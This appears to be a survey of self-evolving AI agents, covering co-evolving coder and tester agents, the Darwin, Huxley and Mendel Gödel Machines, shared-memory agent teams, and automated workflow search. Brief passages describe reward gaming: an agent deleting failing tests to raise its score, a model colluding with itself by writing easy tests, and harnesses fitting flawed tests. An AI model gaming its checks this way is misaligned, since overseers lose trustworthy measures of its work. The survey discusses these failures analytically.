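# How a single AI agent improves itself and how several agents evolve together

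## What it means for one agent, or a team of agents, to evolve

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps. It reads a task, takes an action such as running a program, and uses the result to choose its next action. Developers configure most agents by hand, and these agents don't change after release. Self-evolving agents instead change their own prompts, tools, code or weights (the numerical parameters inside the model) based on experience. Some of the research on them concerns one agent improving alone. The rest concerns teams, in which several agents may change together and their division of labour may change too. The literature uses "evolve" loosely for all of these changes, so comparing the two approaches requires some definitions first.

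### Agents, harnesses and teams

A language model by itself turns text into text. The software around it makes it an agent, and the field's name for that software is the harness: prompts, memory, tools, skills (stored instructions for recurring jobs) and control code. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) borrows an everyday illustration from the documentation of Claude Code, a programming tool: Claude Code is the harness, and Claude is the model inside it. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the harness into three procedures that run in a loop. One builds the context, meaning the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model receives at this step. Another executes the action that the model returns and records the result. The last checks whether to stop. An agent is then the pair of a model and a harness, and for agent number i in a team the notation is

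aᵢ = (mᵢ, hᵢ).

The record of one run, everything that the agent received, did and got back on one task, is a trajectory, τ for short.

The harness has its own letter because it can matter as much as the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test on real software bugs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in one harness and 34% in another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports more mixed results. The harness OpenCode trailed two rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model, but led one of those rivals by 14 points with a different model on a different set of tasks. The paper also cites an experiment in which scores from ten runs of the same set-up varied by as much as 6 points. So an agent that rewrites only its harness may improve a great deal, but the improvement may not carry over to another model, and a gain of a few points in a single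 run may be luck.

Suppose a hotel's booking software charges one night too few whenever a stay crosses 29 February, and a team of three agents takes the bug report. The programmer writes a patch (a change to the code). The tester writes and runs tests, which are small programs that run the patched code on a known input and compare its output with the correct one. The reviewer reads the patch and the test results, then approves the patch or sends it back with comments. All three may run on the same model, but they are different agents because their harnesses give them different instructions and tools.

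A list of agents leaves out who does which job, in what order, and who sends what to whom. This is the collaboration structure, G, and a team is the agents plus that structure:

A = ({a₁, …, aₙ}, G).

*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a team this way, but uses another letter for the structure. By its definition, an agent evolves when its model or harness changes, and a team evolves when G or any of its agents changes. Developers often write G as a workflow, which is a script or graph that a computer can run. Some teams also have an orchestrator, an agent that hands out the work and combines the results.

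Real teams of software agents look much like the invented one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes MetaGPT, an early framework whose agents act as product manager, architect, engineer and tester, each passing documents to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an architect, a coder, a tester and a reviewer that repeat their work in a loop until it ships. *Phoenix* (2026), a system that resolves bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, adds an agent that only writes a test that fails on the unpatched code, to show that the bug exists, and another that analyses new test failures. In all of these, people chose the roles and the order of work in advance.

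### When a change counts as self-evolution

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, put the whole subject into one update rule. In the notation above it reads

A′ = f(A, τ, r).

The new system A′ depends on the old system A, the trajectory τ and the feedback r. The feedback may be a number or a written comment. It may come from outside, such as a test suite passing or failing, or from inside, such as an agent rating its own confidence. The function f, called the self-evolving strategy, may alter models, prompts, memory, tools or G. A designer looks for the f that gives the highest total score over a sequence of tasks, so bugs the system fails to fix while it is still learning lower that total.

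Much depends on r. *Agentic Evolution*, a Sico Team survey of roughly 300 papers, reports that evolution without human involvement works best when there is a deterministic check independent of the system under evaluation. Without one, returns diminish and the system can get worse as it iterates. For the booking bug, such a check would be a test suite that the three agents cannot edit, not the reviewer's opinion.

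Not every update is self-evolution. Gao and colleagues set three criteria:

- The change must depend on experience. If the tester misses the leap-year case and rewrites its own checklist because of that miss, the change qualifies. If the vendor ships a newer model, it does not.
- The change must last and must alter behaviour. A programmer that corrects its patch three times during one task has changed nothing once the task ends, while a saved note on leap years that loads at the start of every later task is a lasting change.
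- The system must have some means of exploring or starting its own learning. An engineer who retrains the programmer every month on data of her own choosing is running an ordinary training pipeline.

The last criterion is the least strict. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that evolution with no human intervention is an aspiration, and they include everything from "proto-evolution", such as revising prompts after feedback, to "strong" self-evolution, where a system diagnoses and reconfigures itself. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also calls full autonomy a long-term goal. In practice, people usually design f, and the system supplies the content of each change.

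The criteria also concern how a change comes about, not whether it is good. A programming agent that learns to delete failing tests because doing so raises its score can meet all three.

### Three ways to carry out a change

The simplest f edits the harness by adding a line to a prompt, a note to memory or a new tool. More elaborate methods build on three older techniques.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples, adjusting its weights to make similar outputs more likely. A team could collect the trajectories in which its patches worked and fine-tune the programmer on them. The technique is stable and simple, but the model learns only what the examples contain, and a person or an automated process has to select them.

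Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of examples. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. A common variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the programmer writes four patches, and they pass 100%, 50%, 50% and 0% of the tests. The mean is 50%, the standard deviation is about 35%, and the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four patches pass every test, all four advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that bug. The programmer therefore stops learning from a fixed set of tests once it has mastered them, which is a large part of the case for letting the tester change as well.

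Evolutionary search doesn't need access to a model's weights. A program keeps a population of candidates, scores each one, discards the weakest, and builds the next population by altering survivors (mutation) or combining parts of two of them (recombination). With agents, a candidate can be a whole harness, and a language model can mutate it by editing the harness's code. Many systems also keep an archive of earlier versions to build new ones from. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code.

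### From a fixed team to co-evolution

The booking team can now stand for four different situations.

In a fixed team, the programmer, tester and reviewer may exchange dozens of messages about the leap-year bug. The tester reports a failure, the programmer revises the patch, the reviewer objects, and the programmer revises it again. The patch improves, but all three agents begin work on the next bug in exactly the same state as they began this one.

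If only the programmer learns, say by saving lessons or by reinforcement learning on test results, the team changes because one of its members has. But the tester still writes the same kind of tests, so the programmer can get better only at what those tests measure.

Several agents may also learn separately. The programmer practises on an archive of old bugs with known fixes, while the tester practises on an archive of programs with known faults. Both improve, and the team may well fix more bugs, but what the programmer learns has no effect on what the tester learns.

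Agents under mutual pressure lose this independence. The tester is rewarded for exposing faults in the current programmer's patches, and the programmer for passing the current tester's tests. Once the programmer handles leap years, leap-year tests no longer earn the tester a reward, so training pushes it to test something else, perhaps stays that cross a clock change. Training then pushes the programmer to handle those too.

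Zong and colleagues propose counting a system as co-evolving only if, between one version and the next, two distinct parts, x and y, have both changed and each has put evolutionary pressure on the other. The fixed team fails this test because its messages alter what the agents do on the current task, but no agent carries anything into the next. The separate learners do change, but they fail because they don't put pressure on each other. A programmer that trains against a tester also fails if the tester learns only from other sources, since the pressure then runs in one direction. The parts need not both be agents. G can be one of them, for instance if the team starts sending patches to the reviewer before the tester, and the agents' skills then adapt to the new order. But if one agent changes both its model and its harness, Zong and colleagues still count it as a single evolving agent. They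 note that another survey calls this case co-evolution, so the boundary is partly a convention.

The definition doesn't include a way to measure pressure. One way to test for it is to freeze one part and see whether the other develops differently. Zong and colleagues gathered published comparisons that used the same model and evaluation in both conditions but froze the counterpart in only one. Letting the counterpart evolve helped in most settings, though the gains shrank as the systems neared a plateau. Because published methods are mostly ones that worked, these comparisons may overstate how often it helps.

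*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) implements the programmer and tester almost exactly as described. A code model writes solutions to short programming problems, and a test model reads each solution and writes five tests aimed at its weak points. The system runs every test against a known correct solution, corrects wrong expected answers and discards tests that do not run. The code model's reward is the share of tests it passes, with half the weight on tests that earlier solutions failed, so that it does not unlearn old fixes. Half of the test model's reward is for writing valid tests, and half is for writing tests harder than the earlier ones.

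The evolving tester gave the programmer a small benefit. For the smallest of three models, the average score on three coding benchmarks was 51.2% before training, 56.2% after reinforcement learning on fixed, human-written tests, and 57.0% after training against the evolving tester. Across all three sizes, scores were between 0.35 and 1.0 points higher with the evolving tester than with fixed tests. These are small open models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. A more lasting limitation is that the method needs a known correct solution, which nobody has for the booking bug when the report comes in.

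*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a borderline case because a single model plays both coder and tester. Every update to one role also changes the other, whether or not the roles put pressure on each other. Zong and colleagues classify it under agents that evolve with an adaptive environment, and treat the tests as part of the feedback. If a single model can read its own code while writing the tests, it can earn easy rewards by writing tests that check nothing difficult. Wang and colleagues call this self-collusion and cite it as their reason for using two models. Their one-model baseline had to write tests without seeing the code, and it still came within about 1.5 points of the two-model system at every size.

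### Where the idea came from

This kind of contest between programmers and testers long predates language models. *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) used evolutionary search to design sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps that put a list in order. For 16 inputs, the shortest network that people had found used 60 exchanges. Hillis evolved a population of 65,536 candidate networks for up to 5,000 generations, scoring each on a sample of test lists. The best result had 65 exchanges, no better than a human design from 1962. One problem was that the population settled on a few decent networks that any small change made worse. Another was that after the first generations almost every viable network passed almost every test, so the tests no longer distinguished good networks from better ones.

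Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, scored by how many of them the network at the same spot on a grid failed to sort. When many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exploited it multiplied, so the networks kept changing. The best network now had 61 exchanges, one more than the record low. Hillis describes the runs with parasites as consistently better and faster. However, the figures he tabulates are best results on one problem, and every run began with 32 exchanges copied from the best human designs.

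Hillis's two populations competed, while those in Potter and De Jong's *Cooperative Coevolution* (2000) work together. Each population evolves one part of a solution, and a part's score depends on how well the whole solution performs. Experiments on string matching and then on neural networks showed that this shared pressure could produce a suitable number of parts without a designer choosing it, and that the parts adapted as the number and roles of the others changed. A programmer, a tester and a reviewer that all train on whether the hotel's bill comes out right are also scored on their joint result. They face the same difficulties: each agent learns beside partners that keep changing (non-stationarity), and a correct bill does not show which agents contributed to it (credit assignment), so a reviewer that approves everything can receive the same reward as the programmer that found the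 missing night.

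## Self-improvement by separate lines of agents and by agents that share experience

An agent that improves alone avoids both difficulties, because no partners change around it and any rise in its test score can be credited to it. Most research on self-improvement by a single agent uses coding agents, because a harness is software, and an agent that gets better at writing software might also get better at rewriting itself. Each edited copy is a new agent, so one agent soon becomes many. The systems below differ in how they choose which copies to build on and in whether one copy can learn from another.

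### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Goedel Machines* (Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for an agent built on a language model. A new testing tool, for example, may help the agent or confuse it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with an experiment that scores the agent after the change.

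Their system starts from one deliberately bare coding agent, with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. The model's weights never change, so in the notation a = (m, h) only h evolves. Each cycle has four steps.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
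2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature that it lacks, and writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The copy is the child.
3. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts fifty more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
4. The child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a code base. It doesn't have to beat its parent.

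The fourth step can keep a child that scores below its parent. In one run, the best agent's line of descent included two such children, which a system that kept only improvements would have discarded. Still, only about half of the children in that run passed the check.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which an agent must repair or extend a real Python code base, often across several files. Polyglot has 225 shorter exercises in several programming languages, mostly confined to one file. On SWE-bench, the starting agent scored 20.0% and the best evolved agent scored 50.0%. On the full Polyglot set, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the best one 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included adding tools to view a file by line number and to replace a single string, and making several attempts at a task and letting a model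 pick the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but later systems still build on this design.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The Polyglot figures here come from a 50-task subset, on which the starting agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
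| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit spoiled everything after it. The version in which the original agent does all the editing tests whether better coders are also better at rewriting agents. If they were not, this version should have matched the full system, but it scored about ten points lower on both benchmarks. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap on that benchmark. The result is still far from an agent that improves itself faster and faster. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey not yet peer reviewed, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept that systems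 have improved how they produce updates in limited settings, but find no proof of "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

Harness changes also differed in how well they carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the best SWE-bench harness, it scored 59.5%, up from 19.0% in the starting harness. In the best Polyglot harness, the same model scored 36.8%, barely above its 35.6% in the starting harness.

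### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that agents that code well produce children that code well. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this on finished runs by comparing each agent's own score with the best score among all its descendants. The correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. Some strong agents had disappointing descendants, and some mediocre ones started the best lines.

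Wang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its clade, a biologist's word for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Their estimate of an agent's promise is

tests passed in the clade / (tests passed + tests failed in the clade).

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tests and its two children pass 20 of 50 each. Agent B passes only 22 of 50, but its children pass 32 and 34. A's own score is higher, at 60% to B's 44%. But A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, has 70 passes out of 150 (47%), while B's has 88 out of 150 (59%), so B is the better parent. The system uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to edit. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution around that agent's estimate and edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when there are few results and narrow when there are many, because a line with only three test results may look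 good or bad by accident.

The Huxley machine also runs tests one at a time, mostly on agents that are doing well, instead of testing every new child on a full batch of tasks. A child that fails its first few tests therefore uses little of the testing budget. The machine creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.

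Wang and colleagues gave the Huxley machine and their own rerun of the Darwin machine the same starting agent, the same models and 800 tests each. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley machine's best agent solved 34 (56.7%) and the Darwin machine's solved 32 (53.3%). On Polyglot they scored 30.5% and 27.1%. Neither gap means much by itself. The Huxley machine's clade estimate and computing time are better evidence for the method. The estimate correlated with later success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The Huxley machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench against the Darwin machine's 1,231, and 347 on Polyglot against 2,385, though some of that saving comes from running tests and edits in parallel rather than from choosing better parents.

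In a larger run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, an agent using GPT-5 mini improved from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested it on tasks from a related benchmark that had not been used in its evolution. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a human-designed harness using the same model. So at least some of the improvement carried over to tasks the system had not practised on.

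### Letting a group of agents pool what they have tried

Both machines grow a tree of agents in which each agent inherits only from its own ancestors. If an agent in one branch invents a good search tool and an agent in another works out how to rerun failing tests, no agent gets both unless one branch reinvents what the other has. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) traced nine tools that drove improvement in their experiments. The best agent from a Darwin-style run had only five of them. Agents in other branches of the same run had found the other four, one of them as early as the ninth cycle.

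Weng and colleagues therefore take a group of parents at each step and let every parent see the records of all the others. To choose the group they compute a novelty value for each agent. An agent's record is a row of ones and zeros, one for each test task that it solved or failed, and the distance between agents i and j is the cosine distance between their rows. For rows of ones and zeros this comes to

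d(i, j) = 1 − (tasks that both solve) / √(tasks i solves × tasks j solves).

Two agents that each solve 25 tasks, 20 of them the same, are 1 − 20/25 = 0.20 apart. An agent's novelty is its average distance to its four nearest neighbours in the archive. The agents with the highest values of

performance × √novelty

become the parents. Take an agent with a performance of 0.60 and a novelty of 0.04, and another with 0.45 and 0.16. The first gets 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the second 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, so the weaker but more unusual agent ranks first. Without the square root it would lead by three to one instead of one and a half to one. Weng and colleagues describe novelty as a mild bias, and in that sense it is, but it can still decide who becomes a parent.

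After selecting the parents, the system pools four things from each: the patches that produced its harness, its attempt at one randomly chosen task that it failed, the full log of that attempt, and the test result. In a reflection step, each parent uses the whole pool to write instructions for changing its own tools, prompts or workflow. An editing step turns these instructions into a patch to that parent's code. The system then tests the patched agents and archives those that compile and can still do basic coding. Two parents therefore produce two children, each built from one parent's code but drawing on the experience of both.

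The experiments used groups of two agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the groups evolved for 30 cycles and the Darwin-style baseline for 60, because it makes only one agent per cycle, so each method produced 60 agents. On Polyglot, the groups evolved for 20 cycles and the baseline for 40.

| | Groups | Darwin-style baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agent | 71.0% | 56.7% |
| Polyglot, best agent | 88.3% | 68.3% |
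| Key tools in the best SWE-bench agent | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Earlier agents that contributed to it | 17 | 9 |
| Cycles to repair a planted bug | 1.4 | 5.0 |

The number of contributing agents is limited evidence that pooling works, because a child that draws on two parents will almost automatically have more ancestors. The tools are better evidence, since five of the eight in the winning agent came from different parents, which is what pooling should produce if it works.

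For the repair test, Weng and colleagues planted a bug in the harness of a randomly chosen agent. The damaged agent then evolved either beside a healthy agent from its original parent group or, as a baseline, alone. Over five trials, the group took one or two cycles to fix the bug, and the lone agent took four to six. The difference is clear, but the healthy partner amounts to a working reference copy. The test therefore measures how much such a copy helps, and is weaker evidence about problems that no member of the group has solved.

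### How much of the gain comes from sharing

Matching the number of agents is a reasonable way to make the comparison fair, and Weng and colleagues also matched the models. Both methods used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two thirds of the agents on SWE-bench and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest, so part of the climb from the initial 20.0% to 71.0% may come from the better model. Weng and colleagues did not publish token counts, but they estimate that each method cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. They get most of that estimate by multiplying the price of testing an agent by the number of agents. Each edit in the group system should use more tokens than one in the baseline, because it involves reading two agents' logs instead of one. But testing 60 agents at the listed prices costs about $12,200, so the extra reading is unlikely to change the total much.

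A bigger gap is that Weng and colleagues report only one evolution run per method and benchmark. The only measure of run-to-run variation for a system of this type is the standard deviation of 2.3 points that Zhang and colleagues found on Polyglot. Differences of 14 and 20 points are far larger, but the 2.3-point figure comes from three runs with other models.

The baseline was also Weng and colleagues' own implementation of the Darwin machine, and it differs from the group system in more than sharing. The groups choose parents by performance and novelty, while the Darwin machine uses performance and the number of children. Weng and colleagues don't report a run with the new selection rule but no pooling, which would have separated the two effects. The two SWE-bench scores may also come from different sets of tasks. A score of 56.7% corresponds to 34 of 60 tasks but to no whole number out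 of 500, and 71.0% corresponds to 355 of 500 but to no whole number out of 60. Their procedure tests most agents on the 60-task set and only the two best on the full 500-task benchmark, which could explain the mismatch, but they don't discuss it.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measures coding ability well. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

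These flaws cast more doubt on the score of 71.0% than on the 14-point gap, since both methods faced broken tests and used models that may have memorised some answers. But the flaws don't cancel out completely, because evolution selects whatever raises the score, and a harness can get better at satisfying a badly written test without getting better at programming. (A later section covers outright gaming of evaluators.) Fresh tasks partly address these problems. Citing worries about memorised answers, Wang and colleagues also ran their evolved agent on SWE-bench-Live, a more recent collection. It solved 27.0%, which beat the previous best of 24.7% but was far below the 61.4% it had scored on SWE-bench Verified with a different model.

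Polyglot is therefore the better half of the evidence for groups. The groups evolved on ten tasks and then faced fifty new ones, and the final scores were 53 and 41 tasks out of 60. Weng and colleagues also note that their 88.3% is well above the 52.0% scored by Aider, a coding agent that people have developed over several years. But Aider's score comes from GPT-5, while theirs comes from an agent that finished its evolution on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the difference could come from the model as well as the harness.

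### Learning from another agent's attempt at the same task

A later system shares experience between branches under tighter controls. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents and changed what the parent gets to see before it edits itself. In the Darwin and Huxley machines an edit usually starts from the log of a single failure. The Mendel machine picks at random among three kinds of edit, depending on which logs are available:

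- A clonal mutation works from one failed attempt, as before.
- A reaction-norm mutation compares the agent's attempts at two different tasks, at least one of them a failure.
- A cross-lineage hybridization compares its attempt with that of an agent from another branch at the same task.

The booking software from the previous section shows why a second log might help. Suppose the programmer fails on stays that cross 29 February and also on stays that cross a clock change. From either log alone, it seems bad with dates. Comparing the two may show that it submitted both times without running the existing tests. If an agent from another branch fixed the leap-year bug, that agent's log may show the missing step directly. The programmer then has to work out what the other agent did differently and build that into its own harness, rather than copy the other agent's source code.

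These comparisons work only if agents from different branches have tried the same tasks. The system therefore keeps a list of every task that any agent has failed and gives those tasks extra weight when it assigns new tests. The comparisons use existing logs, so they require no additional testing.

Liu and colleagues also offer a simplified model of the benefit. If a failed task depends on ten features of the harness, any of the ten could be at fault. If a second failed task shares only three of those features, and a single defect caused both failures, the defect must be among those three. The Mendel machine performs better in simulations based on this idea, but Liu and colleagues set the size of the advantage from comparing logs by hand. When they set it to zero, the system performs like the Huxley machine. The simulations therefore assume that comparing logs helps, and testing that assumption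 requires experiments with real agents.

In those experiments the Huxley and Mendel machines started from the same agent, used the same open model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), and each had 200 tests and 24 edits. Liu and colleagues also recorded how many tokens each kind of edit used, which is information the group experiment lacks, and found the numbers comparable. The last two rows show how the agents that evolved on Polyglot did on benchmarks they had not practised on.

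| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley machine | Mendel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The difference on SWE-bench Verified is three tasks. The difference on Polyglot is much larger, and the agent that produced it also improved on both unfamiliar benchmarks, while the Huxley agent got worse on one and barely changed on the other. The starting score of 68.3% shows how quickly models have improved. A small open model in an unevolved harness now scores close to what the group system reached after 30 cycles, although the two scores may not refer to the same tasks.

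Liu and colleagues then removed one kind of comparison at a time on Polyglot. The score fell from 93.2% to 74.6% without comparisons across branches, and to 79.7% without comparisons across tasks. They take this to suggest that both contribute and that learning across branches matters more. But the Huxley machine, which has neither, scored 77.9%, so a system with only one kind of comparison was within about two tasks of a system with none. The 15-point gain appeared only when both were present. The two kinds may depend on each other, or the full system may have had a lucky run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs. The ablation supports sharing across branches when combined with comparisons across tasks, but offers little support for it alone.

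### A common memory for agents that work side by side

In the systems described so far, sharing happens when one agent rewrites itself, and a fixed program decides who sees what. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of this to the agents. Several agents work on one hard problem at the same time, each in its own workspace, and all can read and write three shared folders. One folder holds every solution so far with its score. Another holds notes, such as what an agent learned from a failure. The third holds skills, including scripts that any agent can run. The agents have no assigned roles, and they influence each other through what they leave in the folders, without sending messages.

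Left to themselves, agents forget to write things down or spend hours on tiny improvements to a poor approach. CORAL therefore interrupts them with timed prompts, which Qu and colleagues call heartbeats. One is an instruction to record what the agent has just learned, another to sort the notes and turn useful ones into skills, and a third, sent after several rounds without progress, to consider a different approach. CORAL also hides the evaluator's inner workings from the agents so that they can't easily tailor solutions to it.

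CORAL mainly evolves the solution and the memory. No agent edits its own code, but notes and skills count as part of the harness, so later work starts from a changed agent. Qu and colleagues call this co-evolution. The agents inform one another, but one agent's score doesn't depend on what the others do, so they put less pressure on one another than a programmer and a tester who train against each other.

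The main test was an exercise from Anthropic in which agents try to make a small program finish in as few processor cycles as possible. The program starts at 147,734 cycles, and the best known result was 1,363. Using Claude Opus 4.6, one CORAL agent got down to 1,350 cycles, and four agents with a shared memory got down to 1,103. The four agents submitted 596 solutions for scoring, while the single agent submitted 56. Qu and colleagues argue that extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because four agents sharing a memory also beat the best of four agents working separately, on this and two other tasks. That comparison uses the same number of agents but may not match the amount of work. If each separate agent made about 56 submissions, as the single agent did, the four made about 224 in total, compared with 596 for the agents sharing a memory.

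A puzzle about packing shapes made of squares gives a fairer comparison, because four agents together made only about twice as many submissions as one agent (67 versus 33). The four agents scored 84.2 and the single agent scored 80.2. The best known score was 87.0.

The logs partly show how the agents shared their work. On the cycle-saving task, 36% of attempts started from another agent's code, and 17% of those set a new best, compared with 9% of all attempts. They accounted for two thirds of all new bests. Agents usually borrow good code, so the higher success rate partly reflects a better starting point. On the packing puzzle, the agents copied code less often and relied more on notes, including a folder of approaches that had never worked.

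Qu and colleagues tested the value of the notes more directly by taking them away from a single agent. Without notes or skills, it got down to only 1,601 cycles instead of 1,350, and it also did worse on the packing puzzle and a scheduling task. A written memory evidently helps even an agent working alone, so some of the benefit of a shared memory doesn't depend on sharing. But agents that read the same notes may come to think alike, which would reduce the variety that makes sharing worthwhile. This hadn't happened to any great extent in the four-agent runs, where the keywords describing any two agents' strategies overlapped by 43% on the cycle-saving task and 31% on the packing puzzle.

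Qu and colleagues repeated the comparison between one agent and four on eleven problems in mathematics and computer systems, using a weaker open model, MiniMax M2.5, in another harness. Four agents did better than one on all eleven, by 0.2% to 21%, and again made more submissions. A single Claude Opus 4.6 agent, which they had run on the same problems, beat the four MiniMax agents on nine and tied on two.

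## Searching for a better team structure before it is used

CORAL's agents have no assigned roles, and each agent in the Gödel machines attempts its tasks alone. A team with roles can also change its collaboration structure, G. The hotel's developers might find that the reviewer catches more mistakes when it sees the tester's full log, or that the team does just as well without a reviewer. They could test such variants by hand, or use a search method that automatically tries many versions of a team on sample tasks and keeps the best one, which then works as a fixed team.

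### How many teams there are to choose from

A search needs a number to maximise. One way to write it is

J = average over the sample tasks of (score − λ × cost),

where λ is the amount of score that the designer will give up to save one unit of cost. Suppose the programmer and tester alone fix 60% of the sample bugs at $0.50 per bug, and adding the reviewer raises this to 64% at $1.00. If a dollar is worth 0.1 of score, the smaller team gets 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 and the larger one gets 0.64 − 0.10 = 0.54, so the reviewer isn't worth its cost. Several of the searches below set λ to zero and look only at the score.

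The number of possible teams grows very quickly with the number of agents. If n agents work in a fixed order, each can send its output to any agent after it, which makes n(n − 1)/2 possible links. Each link is either present or absent, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible structures. Three agents have 3 possible links and 8 structures, five have 10 links and 1,024 structures, and ten have 45 links and about 35 trillion structures. If each of five agents can also use any of ten candidate prompts, every structure has 100,000 versions, which makes about 102 million possible teams.

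Testing a team structure requires running the whole team on sample tasks, with several model calls per task. Gradient-based optimization doesn't help much because the agents exchange text, so there is no gradient of the final score with respect to a link between agents. A practical method has to learn from a few dozen or a few hundred trials.

### Adjusting the probability of each link

*GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives every possible link a probability θ and adjusts these probabilities instead of comparing whole structures one by one. In the original method, every link starts at 0.5, according to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Each round of adjustment has three steps.

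1. The program draws several structures at random, including each link with its current probability and skipping any link that would create a loop.
2. It runs each of these teams on a sample task and records the score.
3. It raises the probabilities of links that were present in high-scoring teams, and lowers those of links that were absent from them.

The third step uses a standard rule from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE. For M sampled structures with scores u₁ to u_M, the new probability of a link is

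θ + (α/M) × sum of uⱼ·gⱼ,

where α sets the step size, and gⱼ is 1/θ if structure j has the link and −1/(1 − θ) if it doesn't. Take the link from the tester to the reviewer, with θ = 0.5, and four sampled teams. Two have the link, and both fix their bug. Two lack it, and one of them fixes its bug. The sum is 2 + 2 − 2 + 0 = 2, so with α = 0.1 the probability rises to 0.5 + (0.1/4) × 2 = 0.55. The rule uses the same team score for every link, so a useless link that happened to be present in good teams rises too. Only averaging over many samples corrects this, which is the credit assignment problem again.

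Zhuge and colleagues tried the method with GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In one experiment, half the agents were instructed to give wrong answers, and the team decided by majority vote. After 200 rounds of four structures each, the team scored about as well as one honest agent working alone. Zhuge and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement over that agent to the honest agents having identical prompts. (A later section covers structures built to tolerate faulty agents.) With seven agents in different roles, the optimised team beat the single agent by 2.1 points, give or take 1.1, over five training runs. In another experiment, they used the same 20 small crosswords to adjust the links and to measure the result, so it can't show whether the structure helps with new crosswords.

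*Generalizing Test-time Compute-optimal Scaling as an Optimizable Graph* (2025) keeps the loop of sampling, feedback and updating, but has a language model propose the changes based on written feedback. It also replaces the penalty λ with a hard limit on computation.

### Writing whole workflows as code

Adjusting the links among a given set of agents can't produce a new role or a loop that repeats until the tests pass, but code can express both. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) use a "meta agent", an agent that programs other agents. The meta agent's designs often call the same model several times with different instructions, so many of them are small teams.

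1. The archive starts with well-known hand-written designs, such as a debate between several copies of a model.
2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new idea in words and programs it. It then reviews the design twice to make sure that it is new.
3. The program runs on a set of validation tasks. If it crashes, the meta agent has up to five attempts to repair it.
4. The design joins the archive with its score, however low.

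Keeping weak designs helped here, as it did in the Darwin machine. The best design for a set of visual puzzles combined three ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored well when they first appeared.

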